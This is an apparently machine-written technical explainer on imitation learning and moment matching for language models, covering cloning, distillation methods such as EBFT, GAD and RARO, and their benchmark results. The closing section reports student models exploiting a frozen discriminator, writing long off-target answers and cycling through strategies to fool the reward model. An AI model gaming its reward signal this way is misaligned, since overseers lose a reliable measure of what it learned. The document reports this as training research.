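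If the signal is wrong only 1 percent of the time, a negative signal reduces the odds by a factor of 99. The odds for the wrong lever fall to 36/99, or about 0.36, of what they were, and the cloned policy recovers. A small change in the task can therefore decide whether cloning succeeds or fails completely. Swamy and colleagues found such sharp boundaries between success and failure in simulations over 2,000 steps, and cloning worked for a wider range of signals when the expert made more mistakes. If the expert is right only 60 percent of the time, the factor of 36 drops to 6.

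An on-policy learner trains on histories that contain its own actions, so it can learn that only the signals, and not its own pulls, are evidence about the correct lever. In the simulations, on-policy learning matched the expert in every setting except when the signal was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information.

### When on-policy matching recovers

For more general tasks, Swamy and colleagues compare the average reward per step on very long trips. If ε is the matching error that remains late in the trip, the average gap is at most ε for reward moments and εH for on-policy value moments. Early errors don't affect either bound. For off-policy value moments, the bound is the sum of the errors at all steps. If the error is 0.1 at each of the first ten steps and zero after that, the two on-policy bounds are zero, but the off-policy bound is 1, half the largest possible gap.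 They prove that in some tasks early errors do produce a gap this large.

On-policy matching recovers fully only if the history reveals enough about the context for the learner to evaluate the relevant test functions, the policy class contains a policy whose matching error eventually falls to zero, and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. Wrong pulls in the lever game have no lasting effect, but a learner that drives off a cliff before it has learned how slippery the road is cannot recover. If the hidden context changes during the trip and each value affects only one step, the history doesn't help.

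Swamy and colleagues also tested cloning and DAgger on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. One learner saw whether it was above or below the target, and the other found out the target speed at step 200. When the policies also received the last five steps of history, cloning got worse on both robots. DAgger's reward did not fall sharply, and by the end of the episode it predicted the expert's actions better than without the history. These tests used an expert who answers questions, so they don't show how well reward matching with only a simulator would do.

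## Matching moments of text in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, called the prefix, and the action is the next token. The model is a policy because it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prefix. T is the number of tokens it writes. Standard training makes each recorded token as probable as possible given the recorded prefix, which is behavioral cloning with the log loss. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the same method applied to chosen examples after general training. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) interprets SFT as inverse reinforcement learning and recovers a reward for every token from the fine-tuned model, much as CoPT-AIL takes its starting reward from a cloned policy.

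Text removes some of the difficulties of driving. The next state is always the old prefix plus the new token, so running the policy requires no simulator. An engineer can also start the learner in any expert state by giving it a recorded prefix, which is seldom possible with a real car. (If the model uses tools or talks to people, part of the environment is unknown again.)

The state also contains the whole history, so a reward at the last step can depend on any property of the finished text. A learner that matches every such reward moment therefore has the same distribution of texts as the expert. Unlike the driver who forgot the traffic light, it can't match the expert's averages while taking different risks.

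Search is still hard in principle, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations. In practice, a pretrained model already assigns good answers a reasonable probability, so the search has a useful starting point.

Choosing the test functions is harder for text than for driving. An engineer can list lane position and following distance for a car, but has no such list for a helpful answer. Two good answers may share few words, and a single "not" can turn a good answer into a bad one.

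Cloned models also drift when they continue their own text. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 measurements by Braverman and colleagues, which found that a model's uncertainty about its next token grew as it generated text, even when the model predicted recorded text well. In a perfect model, this uncertainty would stay level.

### A teacher that answers questions

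In distillation, a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute its probability for every next token after any prefix, including prefixes that only the student would generate. The teacher is then an expert that can be queried, and it gives a full distribution over actions instead of a single action.

Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this access to match both kinds of value moments at once. The objective is the sum of the off-policy and on-policy payoffs, U2 and U3, without the division by T. Each payoff has its own auxiliary value network, a language model with an extra layer that outputs a value for a prefix and a next token. Training starts from a fine-tuned student and repeats three steps:

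1. Generate text with the teacher, and update the off-policy value network to increase the difference between the value of the teacher's tokens and the value of the tokens the student would choose.
2. Generate text with the student, and update the on-policy value network to increase the difference between the value of the tokens the teacher would choose and the value of the student's tokens.
3. After several rounds of these updates (usually five), change the student to reduce both differences.

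In the on-policy part of step 3, the gradient multiplies each token's term by the payoff of the whole text, so it includes the token's effect on later prefixes. DAeQuIL leaves out this effect when it reuses old states.

Jia also proves that if the value functions may be any functions between −1 and 1, each payoff is at most the total variation distance between the two models' token probabilities, summed over the steps. The payoff equals this sum, because a function in this class can take its worst values separately at every prefix. If moment matching does better than minimizing total variation, it must be because the value networks form a narrower class or are easier to train against. In the experiments, total variation came second on average at reducing the moment-matching distances, ahead of three other divergences.

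The next table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter student on five instruction-following tests and a T5-Large student on three specific tasks.

| Test | Measure | SFT | Best earlier method | Jia | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | GPT-4 rating | 46.8 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-4 rating | 40.8 | 53.4 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Vicuna | GPT-4 rating | 34.8 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
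| S-NI | Overlap with reference | 30.4 | 37.4 | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| UnNI | Overlap with reference | 28.6 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| Dialogue summaries | Overlap with reference | 49.8 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| English to German | BLEU (overlap with reference) | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.2 |
| StrategyQA | Accuracy | 60.7 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 64.5 |

The improvements over the best earlier method range from 0.5 to 1.7 points, and some are no larger than the variation between training runs. The student also scored higher than its teacher on seven of the eight tests. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits how far the student can fall below the teacher, but it means the student did not match the teacher's average on these measures.

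The value networks take extra memory, and updating them takes extra time. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their strongest models.

### Feature expectations of text

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), the method of Jelassi and colleagues, needs only recorded texts. It returns to Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, with features from a frozen copy of the model that the engineer wants to train. For a prefix c, let y be the recorded continuation and ŷ a continuation by the student, and let φ be the features of the prefix and continuation together. The loss is

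L = 𝔼_c ‖ 𝔼[φ(c, ŷ)] − 𝔼[φ(c, y)] ‖²

Abbeel and Ng compared one average over all trips, while this loss compares a separate average for each prefix. If the quality of a continuation is w·φ for some weights w of length at most B, which may differ between prefixes, the student's average quality is at most B√L below that of the recorded text.

A dataset usually contains only one continuation of each prefix, so nobody can compute the average features of the human continuations. EBFT uses the features of the single recorded continuation instead. This adds a constant to the loss equal to the variance of the features in human text. Suppose people continue a prefix in two equally common ways, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). A perfect student averages (0.5, 0.5), but its measured loss is 0.5 rather than zero. An engineer can therefore use the measured loss to compare two students on the same data,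 but not to tell how close either one is to perfect.

To reduce the loss, the student writes n continuations of each prefix, and each one gets the reward

r_j = 2 φ(ŷ_j)·φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) Σ φ(ŷ_j)·φ(ŷ_i), summed over the other samples i

The alignment term rewards similarity to the recorded text. The diversity term penalizes similarity to the student's other samples.

Let the recorded continuation have features (0.8, 0.6), and let the student's two samples have features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8):

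| Sample | Alignment term | Diversity term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.72 |

A policy-gradient step makes the second sample more likely relative to the first. With only two samples, the diversity term is always the same for both, but over many batches it determines what the student learns. Suppose people write continuation A, with features (1, 0), 80 percent of the time and B, with features (0, 1), otherwise. If the student generates A with probability p, the average reward is 1.6 − 2p for A and 0.4 − 2(1 − p) for B. The two rewards are equal at p = 0.8, so the student converges to the human proportions. Without the diversity term, A would always have the higher reward, and the student would stop generating B.

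The features are the network's activations at the last token, taken from layers at 25, 50 and 75 percent of its depth. Jelassi and colleagues expect the middle layers to carry more of the meaning and the final layers mostly to predict the next token. The student generates only eight tokens at a time, starting in parallel from many points in the same recorded text. EBFT thus matches reward moments over a short stretch that begins in an expert state. If the student generated only one token and each possible token had its own feature, the loss would compare only next-token probabilities in the expert's states.

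In practice, EBFT also whitens the features, rescaling them so that no direction dominates just because its values are large. Because it estimates the scale from only four samples with thousands of features each, any two different samples almost always have a similarity of exactly zero after whitening. The diversity term then becomes a penalty for exact repetition. It is 0 if all four samples differ, and 4/3 for each of two identical samples if the other two are different. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the whitened method does not minimize any particular loss, so the bound B√L applies only to the ordinary loss, which they measured separately.

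### Results for coding and translation

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT to SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a reward that a program can check. For coding, the reward was whether the generated code passed all its tests, and for translation it was the BLEU score. The coding model had 1.5 billion parameters and the translation model had 1 billion.

| | Before training | SFT | RLVR | EBFT |
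|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, solved in one attempt | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Coding, solved within 16 attempts | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Coding, cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Coding, feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Translation quality (COMET) | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Translation, cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |
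| Translation, feature-matching loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.578 |

Lower is better for both cross-entropy, the log loss on held-out text, and the feature-matching loss. EBFT did as well as RLVR on coding without running any tests. RLVR did better than EBFT on some measures when it started from a fine-tuned model. It solved 52.9 percent of coding problems in a single randomly sampled attempt, against 51.0 percent for EBFT, and had the highest BLEU score, which it was trained to maximize.

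RLVR made the model's programs more likely to pass their tests, but it also more than doubled the cross-entropy on coding, which means the model became worse at predicting human code. Some of the model's programs called functions that they never defined, and some of its translations began well and then drifted into lists of other languages.

EBFT reduced cross-entropy more than SFT, although SFT minimizes this quantity directly. On coding, it did so even when Jelassi and colleagues left out the small cross-entropy term they usually add to EBFT. They point out that when the student is already close to the data, whitened feature matching approximates the same divergence that SFT minimizes. This explains why the two goals do not conflict, but not why EBFT reduced cross-entropy more. On raw code without tests, where RLVR cannot run, the two methods had almost the same cross-entropy (0.499 for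 EBFT and 0.501 for SFT), but EBFT solved 54.8 percent of problems in one attempt and SFT solved 50.4 percent.

The improvement in feature matching also extended to texts much longer than the eight tokens used in training. Features from a network with random weights worked only slightly worse than pretrained ones, unlike in the control tasks that Jain and colleagues used to test SFM. Features from a larger model did not help. Removing the whitening, or averaging the activations over all tokens instead of taking the last, reduced performance the most. Each update takes longer with EBFT than with SFT. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters.

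### Training a discriminator on whole answers

A discriminator can replace the fixed features. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a setting in which the teacher returns only text, but the student needs feedback on its own current answers. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, gets this feedback from a discriminator that starts as a copy of the student and gives each complete answer a score D. Its loss for a teacher answer y and a student answer ŷ to the same prompt is

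−log σ( D(y) − D(ŷ) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The student generates eight answers to each prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. The discriminator keeps training at the same time.

GAD compares complete answers from the student and the teacher, so it belongs with reward moments, with the whole reward at the last step. Like GAIL, it does not use an integral probability metric. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible score is log(teacher's probability / student's probability), plus a constant for each prompt. This score is AIRL's reward applied to whole answers.

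In tests of GAD, GPT-4o rated each answer against its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 52.1 on held-out prompts from the training source, compared with 50.6 for SFT on the teacher's answers and 51.7 for the teacher itself. In almost all comparisons with SFT and the original models, human raters preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30 percent of the time.

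*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the idea to reasoning. Its learner, RARO, writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the demonstrations contain only the expert's answers, just as a driving video leaves out the driver's actions. Cloning would require summing the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that could lead to the expert's answer, which is infeasible. A discriminator avoids this sum because it evaluates only the answer.

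RARO's discriminator, which the paper calls a critic, is the same language model as the policy with a different prompt. In the basic version, the reward is the critic's probability that an answer came from the expert. The gradient for updating this reward is an average over expert answers minus an average over the policy's answers, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so RARO also matches reward moments. But as the policy improves, a critic that sees one answer at a time can't reliably tell whether it came from the expert, and its feedback becomes noise. The final version therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer together and lets it call a tie, which earns partial credit.

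| Task and model size | SFT | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers), 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (general mathematics), 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem, 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | Not applicable |

On Countdown, RARO learned to try a combination, check it and go back if it failed, so a wrong step used up some tokens instead of ruining the whole answer. Its accuracy rose from 33.1 percent with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3 percent with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7 percent.

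The mathematics results are weaker evidence for tasks without a verifier. When a problem has only one correct answer, two matching answers are an obvious tie, so seeing the pair gives the critic some of the information in an answer key. Poetry has no answer key, and GPT-5, as the judge, still chose the expert's poem in most comparisons.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its discriminator can give rewards during the reasoning as well as at the end, and the learned reward can help locate errors.

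### How a student exploits the discriminator

A frozen discriminator is a single fixed test function, and the student only has to produce text that scores well on it. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator on a fine-tuned student's answers and then freezing it. After about 300 more training steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept training the discriminator, the student's training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

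Even so, the 14-billion-parameter GAD student's answers to the held-out prompts averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher's 329. The original model averaged only 322 tokens on these prompts, and the SFT student 319, which does not fit Ye and colleagues' explanation that GAD preserves the original model's lengths. If GPT-4o favors longer answers, some of GAD's higher score may come from length. Comparing simple moments of the student's and teacher's answers, such as average length or the share that contain a list, can reveal differences the discriminator may have missed.

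A discriminator that keeps learning can also forget. Cai and colleagues found that the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the discriminator, returning to old ones once the discriminator no longer detected them. They therefore drew half of the discriminator's training pairs from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, about the same as SFT. Even with the store, the rewards still oscillated during training on poetry.

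Ma and colleagues made a similar change to GAD, drawing half of each discriminator batch from recent steps. This raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD across two students and three judges. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead of six times.

Keeping answers from recent students in the batch makes the reward react less to the latest student. Suppose the teacher gives answer A in 80 percent of cases and B in 20 percent, while the current student does the reverse. The best discriminator then scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half the time and their answers make up half of the student answers in the batch, the difference is only 2.01.

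The same formula shows that training the discriminator on old answers can also bias the student. Once the student matches the teacher by giving A in 80 percent of cases, a discriminator trained only on new answers scores A and B equally, so the scores don't push the student to change. If the same old answers make up half the batch, A still scores 0.77 higher, which pushes the student past 80 percent. This bias fades as newer answers replace the old ones. In the main experiments, the store held only about 16 steps of answers, so it could not protect against strategies that the student had abandoned long before.
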